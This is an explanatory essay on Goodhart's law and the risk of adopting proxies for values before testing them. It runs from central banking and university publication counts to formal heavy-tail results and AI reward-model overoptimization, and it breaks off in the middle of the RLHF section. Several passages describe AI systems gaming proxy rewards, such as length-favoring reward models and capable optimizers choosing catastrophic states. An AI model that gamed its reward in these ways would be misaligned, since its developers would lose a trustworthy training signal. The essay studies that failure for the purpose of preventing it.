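# Adopting measurable proxies for values before testing whether they are valid

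## What a proxy for a value is, and what it means to adopt one too early

A proxy for a value is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Schools want children to learn and look at test scores. Governments want their citizens to live well and look at gross domestic product. Companies that train AI systems want good behavior and reward outputs that a scoring model rates highly. Using a proxy is often sensible, because decisions need some basis, but it also often fails. A measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone uses it for control, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Much depends on what an institution knew about a measure when it began using it to make decisions, and what it learned only afterwards.

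### The terms, in one university department

Suppose a university department wants its members to do good research. That goal is the *target*. Nobody can measure good research directly, so the head of department counts publications instead, and the count is the *proxy*.

A proxy has little effect until its *adoption*, when it is given authority over decisions, rewards or training. For example, a department might begin to hire, promote and pay people based on a count. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, make the same distinction between a measure, which is any rule that assigns a number to a state of affairs, and a metric, which is a measure that someone uses to make decisions. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, argues that turning a measure into a metric changes the measure, because the people subject to it react to the new rules.

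How strongly they react depends on *optimization pressure*, which is how hard a person, institution or algorithm searches for ways to raise the proxy. A head of department applies a little by mentioning the count at annual reviews, and a great deal by dismissing everybody below the median. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows why this matters for an AI agent pursuing a proxy reward that conveys only limited information about the true one. Under a mild condition, some proxy will improve on present performance, however little information it conveys, if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes its proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy conveys an astronomical amount of information. Whether publication counts are a good proxy therefore depends on how hard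 people will try to raise them.

*Validity* is the degree to which changes in the proxy reflect changes in the target, for a stated use. The use matters because a publication count may be adequate for noticing that a colleague has stopped working but nearly useless for choosing between two strong candidates. An *outcome check* compares the proxy with later or better evidence about the target. After ten years, for example, the department could ask outside readers which of its papers had mattered, or check which of its results other laboratories had been able to repeat. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as blood pressure, with how long patients live.

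Universities hire faculty by publication records partly because better evidence does not exist yet. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that a proxy people compete on has to be ready within a limited time. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but they cannot, so hiring committees that go by publication records lack that information too. Convenience is another reason, though a weaker excuse. Manheim's example is the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The physicist J. E. Hirsch recommended it as very easy to find by sorting a database, and in Manheim's judgment the availability of the data largely dictated the choice.

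### Three kinds of proxy

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximizing a proxy does harm, Neth describes three ways a proxy can fall short of its target. Suppose the true value of a situation is a function *u* of *n* features of the world.

A *subset proxy* is a function of only *k* of those features, where *k* is smaller than *n*. Neth's example is the same department. Research success depends on how many papers the members publish and on how significant and original the papers are, but the count includes only the first. At the start, rewarding publication may well raise research success. But the members' time is limited, and eventually they publish many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while research success falls.

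A proxy can also include every feature that matters but weigh them wrongly. If true value is α*x* + β*y* and nobody knows α or β, the department may settle for *x* + *y*. Suppose it gives one point for an article and one for a dataset, but a good dataset is worth five articles to the field. A member who has time for either one dataset or three articles will write the articles, which score three points instead of one, and the field will lose the value of two articles. These numbers are invented, but Manheim observes that datasets and software attract fewer citations, and less reward, than their importance deserves.

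A *correlated proxy* is a measured quantity that is correlated with what people value but is not part of it. The department might record conference attendance, which is not itself research, because active researchers travel a lot. If the department rewards attendance, it will get more of it, but whether it also gets more research depends on why the two were correlated. Neth remarks that such correlations are fragile and may vanish under optimization pressure.

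Which kind of proxy a measure is depends partly on how one describes the target. Someone who thinks each published paper has a little value in itself will treat the publication count as a subset proxy, and before trusting it should find out what happens to originality as the count rises. Someone who thinks a paper is only a sign of the thinking behind it will treat the same count as a correlate, and should want a reason to expect the link between papers and thinking to hold once papers help people get promoted.

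### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began with a proxy that had an excellent record. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart, one of its economists, whether the amount of money people wanted to hold was predictable. He found a quite stable statistical relationship between money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used his result as one argument for ending the direct credit controls that British banks had worked under almost continuously since 1939. It reasoned that if the demand for money was stable, interest rates alone could keep it in check. After the controls ended in 1971, bank lending and broad money, the wider measure that the Bank preferred, grew far faster than the relationship implied, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it.

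Goodhart (1997), in the memoir *Whither Now?*, puts much of the blame on the change of regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering far better interest rates. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart was intrigued that, in most developed countries, the worst breakdown nearly always occurred in whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain, the relationship for narrow money, which the Bank had not made its main measure, remained stable. In his reference entry *Goodhart’s law* (reposted in 2018), he recalls that each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate with the most stable relationship to incomes up to that date, so the choices had not been careless.

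Goodhart turned the pattern into a joke at a conference in Sydney, which the Reserve Bank of Australia's list of conference volumes dates to July 1975. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He has since called this a throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deep analysis. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a change of policy changes the behavior that earlier data recorded. But he thinks his own law is somewhat more general, because the authorities who set a target want to show success and may bend their own conduct or overlook manipulation to do so. In *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) corrects a common misreading by explaining that the law concerns real regularities, not flukes, and that these depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data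 were collected.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea through the study of social programs, arguably before Goodhart. He gave a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. According to Campbell's law, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt the indicator will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell thus adds damage to the social processes themselves to Goodhart's remark, which concerns a relationship that stops being informative.

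One of Campbell's cases is the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a force has solved. Where superiors judged police by it, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Another is a school experiment in Texarkana, whose organizers paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to items on that test. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously. He thought tests might well be valuable indicators of achievement under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but he objected to making the scores the goal.

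The sentence that most people now quote came two decades later. In *'Improving ratings'*, about the spread of audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) drew on a 1996 chapter on accountability by Keith Hoskin and wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." "Target" here means a number that people have to hit, not the thing they really want. Strathern's wording made the idea easy to remember and spread it well beyond central banking, but also made it cruder. Goodhart had written that regularities *tend* to collapse, and under Campbell's law corruption increases the more a measure is used, whereas Strathern's sentence implies that a measure stops being good as soon as it becomes a target. Taken literally, that is too strong, since a proxy under light pressure can remain useful.

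### What makes adoption premature

*Premature adoption* means giving a proxy authority before outcomes have shown that improving the proxy improves the target under the pressure it will face. Using an imperfect measure is not premature in itself, because all proxies are imperfect and a department that waited for a perfect one would have to hire on weaker information, such as gossip. Suppose the department finds that its best researchers over the past twenty years also published the most. Nobody gained much by publishing more during those years, so the record does not show whether publication count would still track quality if hiring depended on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does not claim that every proxy becomes harmful, but it states that a correlation in reference data is limited evidence and that a proxy needs validation under the selection pressures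 it will guide.

By this standard, the Bank of England adopted Goodhart's relationship too early, despite its good record. British banks had operated under credit controls for three decades, and the Bank relied on the relationship in the decision to remove them. It could not yet have had any evidence about how the relationship would behave without controls.

Adopting a measure too early is a different mistake from choosing a bad one. Conference attendance would be a poor measure of research whenever a department adopted it, and ten more years of data would only make that clearer. An untested count may turn out to be valid, in which case the department was lucky. A good measure can also decay after a department has tested it with real money at stake, found that it works and adopted it. Fifteen years later, for example, the count might lose its meaning because new journals have appeared that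 will print anything. Manheim likewise separates measures that never fitted the goal from formerly useful ones that people keep applying after they stop being valid. The remedy for decay is to repeat the test, which assumes that the department ran one in the first place.

A proxy can be given a small amount of authority at first, so its first use need not be premature, even though only pressure can produce evidence about how people behave under pressure. Texarkana was an experiment with real payments, and an outside evaluator caught the contractors teaching the test items. It is better to discover this before paying every school that way. Similarly, a department could let the publication count decide one modest prize for a few years and read the winning papers.

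### From choice to outcome check

A proxy usually goes through five steps. The department *chooses* the publication count, probably because a database already supplies it. It *adopts* the count for hiring and promotion. Its members *optimize* for the count, some by working harder and some by cutting one paper into three. *Entrenchment* follows, as habits, contracts, data and trained behavior build up and make the proxy hard to replace. By then, people who were promoted for their counts sit on the appointments committee, and job contracts specify a number of papers. At some point the department does an *outcome check* and learns whether its research got better. The steps overlap in practice, since members start adjusting as soon as they hear of the plan.

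If the count is invalid, the harm it does depends largely on the order of the last two steps. Suppose the department loses an amount *L* of good research for each year the count stays in force. The total loss is *L* × (*T* + *R*), where *T* is the number of years until the check and *R* is the number of years it then takes to remove the count. A check after three years, before much depends on the count, might lead to its removal within one more year, for a loss of 4*L*. If the check comes after twelve years and removal takes eight, the loss is 20*L*. A late check increases the loss both by extending the wait and by letting the count become entrenched, which makes it slower to remove.

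The sum overstates the benefit of an early check, because a proxy can pass at first and fail later. Neth calls a proxy *locally valid* if raising it also raises true value near the starting point, and a sensibly chosen proxy may well be valid in that sense. In its first years, the department might get more good research by rewarding publication. A check made then would pass the publication count, even if the count fails once members have used up the honest ways of raising it. An early check therefore protects the department only if it tests the proxy under something like the pressure it will eventually face. Repeated checks may also be hard to interpret because, as Neth notes, the effects on true value can be delayed, and other causes can raise or lower it in the meantime.

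## Why a proxy that fits past data can fail once it is optimized

Suppose that in a department's records from the last twenty years, publication count has a correlation of 0.9 with quality as judged by outside readers. The head of department therefore proposes hiring whoever has the most publications. Once the department does this, it will select unusual people, and others will change how they work to get hired. The correlation may survive these changes, or it may break down in one of several ways, only some of which the department could have foreseen from its old records.

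### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had described earlier in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The post illustrates each with the link between height and basketball skill.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise, and it happens whenever the proxy and the target are not exactly the same thing. Height helps in basketball, but other things matter too, so a coach who picks the tallest person available gets someone whose height probably overstates their skill. Garrabrant judged that the best player of the day was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably have been worse. Past data show this failure better than any other, because the scatter around the trend can be measured. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest to overcome, since one can use Bayes' rule to work out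 how far to discount a high score. A reply to Garrabrant, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this is merely irreducible error and irrelevant to a law about things going unexpectedly wrong. That seems fair if the department has looked at the scatter, though it may still be surprised if it has looked only at the trend.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimization leads outside the range that anyone has observed. For example, the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, people have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line for a curved relationship, and the error is too small to notice until they move far along the curve. In the other, a different process takes over beyond some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read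 too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so measured wind speed stops tracking damage where the damage is worst. If nobody in the department's records published more than eight papers a year, the records hold no direct evidence about people who publish forty. Even if the records include one or two such people whose work is dreadful, so few cases will barely change the overall correlation.

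*Causal* failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the target. A person who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball. Practice would improve their skill, the proxy, but not their height, the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI training, where the proxy is the score from a reward model, a model trained to score outputs as people would. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model can learn to favor length. Training for a higher score then produces longer answers that are no better. Past data cannot show whether length itself makes answers good, because the correlation would look the same either way. An experiment that lengthened randomly chosen answers could test this.

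Garrabrant notes that causal failure does not occur when one only selects among existing cases without changing them. The department would avoid this failure if it hired people who had built up their publication lists before hearing of the rule, but not if it paid its own members for each paper.

*Adversarial* failure requires other people or agents with their own goals. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, gives the example of IBM once paying programmers per line of code, which would make line count an even worse guide to productivity than before. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. They distinguish such cases, where the reward creates the motive, from cases where someone already has an aim and arranges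 for the official metric to serve it. Past data are least useful for predicting adversarial failure. People had no reason to pad their publication lists when nothing depended on them, so a clean record from that time doesn't show whether they will cheat once something does. Garrabrant considers adversarial failure the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

The mechanisms often work together. A department member who splits one study into six papers games the paper count and also pushes it to values the department has never seen.

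### When the errors are normal

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the target and *ξ* is the error. Let *G* and *ξ* be independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Then *M* has variance 2, and its covariance with *G* is 1. For normal variables, the expected target at a given score is the covariance divided by the variance of the score, times the score:

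E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m*/2.

A candidate who scores 3 therefore has an expected *G* of 1.5, and the other 1.5 points are, on average, luck. But a candidate who scores 2 has an expected *G* of only 1, so the department should still take the higher scorer. Arbital, crediting Garrabrant, points out that picking the highest proxy remains the best strategy in this case, however many candidates there are.

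The loss is also moderate. If the department could see *G* directly and chose the best of 1,000 candidates, it would get a *G* of about 3.24 on average. Choosing by *M*, it gets about 2.29, or 71 percent as much. That share equals the correlation between *M* and *G* (0.71) and is the same for a pool of any size. The department could learn this from old records, because the same straight line fits ordinary and extraordinary candidates.

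Picking the option with the highest estimated value can go badly wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. An example on Arbital has ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. None of the estimates is biased. Yet the action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because only a very uncertain estimate can go very high by accident. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Shrinking each estimate according to its uncertainty corrects for it, but only if the uncertainties are known. A wide search will also find the estimates whose uncertainty someone has misjudged.

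### When large errors are common

Normal errors have thin tails. An error at least three standard deviations above the mean happens about once in 740 cases, and one at least six above happens about once in a billion. Many quantities have fatter tails. Under a power law, doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by some fixed factor, such as eight, however large the error already is. Publication counts could easily have errors of this kind, for instance if one candidate belongs to a physics collaboration that lists every member as an author of every paper.

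*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same model, *M* = *G* + *ξ*, and analyzes what happens as one keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction *α* of cases ranked by *M*. Its main theorems assume that the error *ξ* is independent of the target *G* and has finite variance.

| Target *G* | Error *ξ* | Effect of stricter selection on *M* |
|---|---|---|
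| Normal | Normal | Correlation among the selected cases shrinks toward zero, but extremely slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Correlation reaches zero at a certain strictness, and the expected target levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Expected target rises, then falls back to its unselected average; correlation turns negative |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the target's | Correlation tends to 1 |
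| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than the target's | Correlation turns negative |

They call Goodhart's law *weak* when the correlation between the proxy and the goal is near zero among the top cases, so further optimization is useless, and *strong* when that correlation is negative.

A proxy that equals the target plus unrelated noise can be negatively correlated with the target among cases that score above a high threshold. This can happen when the noise follows a power law, because errors above a large value exceed it by an average amount proportional to that value. Suppose the threshold *M* is 10, the target *G* lies between 0 and 1, and the density of the error falls as the fifth power of its size. A case with *G* = 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass. Errors that large exceed 9 by 3 on average, so the mean passing score is 13. A case with *G* = 0 needs an error of at least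 10, and the average excess is 3.33, so the mean passing score is 13.33. Passing cases with lower values of *G* therefore tend to have higher scores.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give general conditions for the two extremes, again for independent errors. In the bad case, three things hold:

- The target has a finite mean.
- The error is *subexponential*. For large *x*, the chance that two independent errors sum to more than *x* is about twice the chance that one alone exceeds *x*, which means that a huge total nearly always comes from a single huge error.
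- The target's tail is sufficiently thinner than the error's. For some *p* > 1, *t*<sup>*p*</sup> P(*G* > *t*) / P(*ξ* > *t*) tends to zero as *t* grows.

The expected target among the selected cases then returns to its ordinary average as the selection threshold rises, so the most extreme selection does no better than picking at random. The expected target instead grows without bound if the target has a finite mean but no upper limit, and if the chance that the error exceeds *t* + 1, divided by the chance that it exceeds *t*, tends to zero as *t* grows. Normal errors meet the condition on the error, but exponential errors do not, because their ratio is constant.

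If a proxy's error is independent of the target, thick tails in the error can erase everything that milder selection had gained, but they cannot make selection worse than choosing at random. A better candidate is always at least as likely to score above a given threshold as a worse one, so the selected group's average on the target cannot fall below that of the whole pool.

Optimizing a proxy does real harm only if its errors depend on the target. In the department's case, the people with the most extreme publication counts might be those who think the least. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, so checking the error's average and spread would reveal no problem. However, the error distribution has a thicker tail where the target is worse. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the expected target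 falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption of independence. They define four outcomes of ever stricter selection:

- *No Goodhart*: the proxy stays positively correlated with the target, which approaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation fades to zero, but the target still approaches its maximum.
- *Weak*: the expected target stays below some level short of its maximum.
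- *Strong*: the expected target falls to its minimum.

"Strong" is thus a worse outcome here than in the 2024 paper, where it meant only a negative correlation among the top cases.

If target and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, and *a* is larger than *b*, selecting for a high proxy raises the expected target whatever the covariance. When the proxy must exceed a high threshold *m*, the expected target is approximately *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). Since *a* + *c* is also the covariance between proxy and target in the whole population, old records would correctly predict the direction in which selection moves the target.

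In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, the target is exponential with mean 1, and the error follows a power law but tends to be larger where the target is smaller. For a high bar *m*, the expected target is roughly (*η*/*m*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where *η* is the smallest possible error and *b* now stands for the power at which the density of the error falls. With *η* = 1 and a bar of 10, that is about 0.01 for *b* = 3 and 0.001 for *b* = 4. The expected target is lower with the thinner tail because, when huge errors are rarer, seeing one is stronger evidence that the target is close to zero. How bad the outcome will be therefore depends on where in the population the large errors fall as well as on how thick the tail is.

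For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough guide, selecting a fraction no smaller than √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation in the whole population. At the department's correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about the top half. At 0.99 it means keeping the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normally distributed instead, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 would remain informative down to roughly the best one in fifty billion. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the shape of the tail, which can't be determined from the correlation coefficient. Tail events are rare, and a department with a few hundred past members will have seen almost none.

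A proxy can also fail only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples with power laws on both sides, the proxy and target have a correlation above 0.99999, and the harmful effect appears only at about the top one in four million. A trial that selected the best one in a thousand would not have revealed the problem, but an AI system that searches through billions of options could reach the point where the proxy fails.

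El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a more realistic case, in which an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward what they have already consumed. The test used to choose between algorithms underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, test scores and true scores for user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the algorithm with the highest test score had a true score of only 986, while the best true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how an algorithm can change its users after release in ways that a test on fixed data misses.

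### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it leaves things out, even if it perfectly measures everything it covers. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. More of any attribute is better, and each has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, and a cost function that rises with every attribute determines which states of the world are feasible.

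Their first theorem is that if the robot maximizes the proxy and settles on some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, freeing some resources without affecting the proxy. Using those resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

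Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best outcome is 5 of each, for a total utility of 20. Maximizing the proxy instead gives about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1.

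Neth observes that the proof requires the proxy to rise with each feature it includes, but does not require the same of true utility. The proof therefore also covers proxies that are correlated with true utility. If a department cares only about research but rewards only conference attendance, and both take time, research will eventually get no time.

The theorem does not yet show that maximizing a proxy is bad. Suppose true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the proxy is *y*, and *x* + *y* may not exceed 5, with neither below zero. Putting everything into *y* then maximizes true utility too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, which Neth calls *Compactness*, that for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Their second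 theorem is that this condition holds if and only if, for any level of utility, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, there is a minimum for that attribute low enough that optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or below.

Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem applies only if the minimum is low enough, which may not be true in a given case. For example, a department's research can become only so unoriginal, and the gain in volume might outweigh that loss. Compactness is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. With such a function, every feasible state meets a low enough utility threshold, and these states extend without limit toward smaller and smaller amounts. But proxies can plainly fail even when utility has a lower limit.

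### Worse than the best, or worse than before

Neth's example has two features, *x* and *y*, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is *x* + *y*, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> cannot exceed 20. Within these limits, true utility is highest at *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32, where it is about 6.64. Maximizing the proxy instead leads to *y* = 0 and *x* ≈ 4.25, where true utility is about 4.25.

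Suppose the world starts at (3, 3). Some of the budget is unused, so an optimizer that gives up beauty only when it has to will first raise happiness without reducing beauty.

| Happiness *x* (the proxy) | Beauty *y* | True utility *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy is locally valid because true utility at first rises with it and comes close to its maximum. An outcome check at that point would give an excellent result. By the time the proxy reaches 4, the whole gain in true utility has been lost, and adding the last quarter of a point of happiness reduces beauty by two points.

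If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the optimizer ends in the same place, but true utility has risen from 4 to 4.25. It may have passed through (4, 2), where utility was 6, so maximizing the proxy still missed most of the possible gain. Maximizing a proxy can therefore improve on the starting point even when the result is far from the best available.

Neth proposes a separate condition for each comparison. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Together with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, this implies that maximizing the proxy will miss the optimum. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If so, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse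 than they were at the start. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points because beauty is well above its minimum in the best state, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

Both conditions require less of a theory of value than Compactness does. Minimal Balance requires specifying only which states are best, and Actual Balance only which states are better than others, not by how much. Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would be unlikely to give nothing to everyone absent from the negotiations. The argument for Actual Balance is that the present world is already somewhat well-rounded. This is plausible for a decent department but less so for a dreadful one. If a department produces almost no research, rewarding quantity alone might well improve it, even if the rewards continue indefinitely.

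Two measures of proxy loss quantify this distinction. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest achievable true utility minus the true utility at the state that maximizes the proxy. In the example, it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. *Actual proxy loss* is the present true utility minus the true utility at that same state, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). Ideal loss is also the most that better measurement can be worth. If finding and maximizing true utility uses up 1 unit of utility, it is worthwhile here, but if it uses up 3, the crude proxy is the better choice.

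The theorems describe where optimization ends up. Neth acknowledges that they don't cover how quickly it gets there, and that they leave out uncertainty and strategic behavior. A department that pushes the count only gently may stay in the upper rows of the table for decades. Neth suggests stopping when true utility starts to fall, which requires someone to notice the fall.

### What a correlation before adoption can establish

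The department's 0.9 correlation comes from people it hired in other ways, so it doesn't show what will happen if the department hires by the count. Sienicki and Sienicki formally distinguish a correlation, which describes a reference distribution of outcomes, from the case for maximizing a proxy, which depends on the expected consequences of each available policy. Even when a proxy and its target are positively correlated, the policy that does best on the proxy can be the worst for the target.

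A stricter test, such as requiring the proxy to agree with the target almost everywhere, can still admit a proxy that fails once it is optimized. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models such a test for AI systems, in which developers release a system only if its values differ from human values in at most a fraction *β* of all possible states. A proxy is *catastrophic* if optimizing it without limit drives human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the method of optimization. If the number of states is finite and people regard none of them as perfect, some catastrophic proxy passes the test whenever *β* allows even one disagreement.

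Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which gives four possible settings. People value three of these at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes the trains collide, at 0. A system that agrees on the first three but values the collision at 1.0 passes any test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the settings. If it is powerful enough, it will choose the collision. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so the test would have to rule out disagreement on even one setting, which is less than a tenth of a percent of them. Cross and colleagues find that the test can be looser if people regard many states as perfect. In a version with continuous states, however, some catastrophic proxies pass the test no matter how strict it is. The example also answers Neth's complaint that the 2020 model considered only proxies that leave features out, since here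 the proxy covers every state.

These results show what could pass the test, not what training is likely to produce. The test weighs every state equally, while an optimizer seeks the one with the highest score. The test therefore gives no protection against a system that values a collision above everything else, although such a system may be unlikely to arise by accident.

A trial with a weak optimizer is also poor evidence that a proxy is safe to optimize. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* compares two humanoid robots. One acts on an untrained network, falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary reward function. It would probably rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The first robot is harmless because it is incompetent, so its safety record is no evidence that an objective is safe. Similarly, a department whose members have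 not yet worked out how to raise their counts can learn little about the measure from the absence of problems so far.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further and argue that nobody can predict the point at which optimization will make a proxy fail. A trained model always differs somewhat from what its developers intended, because they cannot specify their intent exactly and because training is imperfect. Without a mathematical description of that difference, they argue, developers cannot tell a harmless gap from one that leads to collapse under strong optimization. The results on tails support this, since two proxies with the same correlation can behave in opposite ways at the extremes. Maier and colleagues also think that harmful failure is plausibly the default under strong optimization. That is harder to establish, because it depends on how errors are distributed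 and how they relate to the target. When errors are normal, or have thinner tails than the target, the proxy keeps working.

People can sometimes measure the effect of optimization pressure directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) does this for the training of language models. The department could try something similar on a small scale. To allow for noise, it can ask readers who have not seen the counts to judge the people it selected. To learn about extremes, it can look closely at the few researchers with the longest publication lists instead of adding more ordinary ones to the sample. To find out whether rewarding papers produces better research, it has to reward some members, preferably chosen at random, and compare their work with that of the others. To learn how people will game the count, it has to tell them about the reward and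 make it large enough to be worth gaming.

Even then, the result holds only for the level of selection pressure used in the trial. If the department hired from the top half of candidates by publication count and got good researchers, it has evidence for doing that again, but not yet for hiring the one candidate in a thousand with the most publications.

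## What experiments on AI training show about over-optimized proxies

Researchers who train AI models can learn within a few hours whether optimizing a proxy led them astray, while a university department may need decades to learn the same about its publication count. The researchers can optimize a model against a proxy, grade the results with a measure they trust more, and then repeat the experiment with a better proxy or stronger optimization.

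### From human choices to a training target

Developers of language models want helpful and accurate answers, but no formula computes helpfulness, and people cannot read every answer a model writes during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets around both problems in three steps.

First, a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.

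In the second step, they fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number *r*. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

An answer that scores one point higher than its rival should be chosen 73 percent of the time, and one that scores two points higher should be chosen 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions.

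In the third step, the reward model scores the language model's answers in place of people, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the objective as the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They point out that the training signal is still a proxy if developers replace the human judges with an AI judge, or the reward model with a program that checks final answers.

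People's choices may differ from what they really want, and a reward model may predict those choices wrongly. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* sets aside the first problem and focuses on the second, which is easier to measure. A reward model can score any answer, including answers unlike those that people compared, so researchers can train extensively against it and then have the original judge evaluate the results.

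### The 2022 experiments on reward models

Asking people that often is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score was the *gold reward*. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by choosing the answer it scored higher in each pair. The researchers used 90 percent of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold reward.

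The experiments optimized against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, with no further training. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself to raise the proxy score.

Gao and his co-authors compared amounts of pressure using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. Each answer from the optimized system has a ratio between its probability under that system and its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the optimized system's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed. They defined the distance *d* as the square root of the KL divergence.

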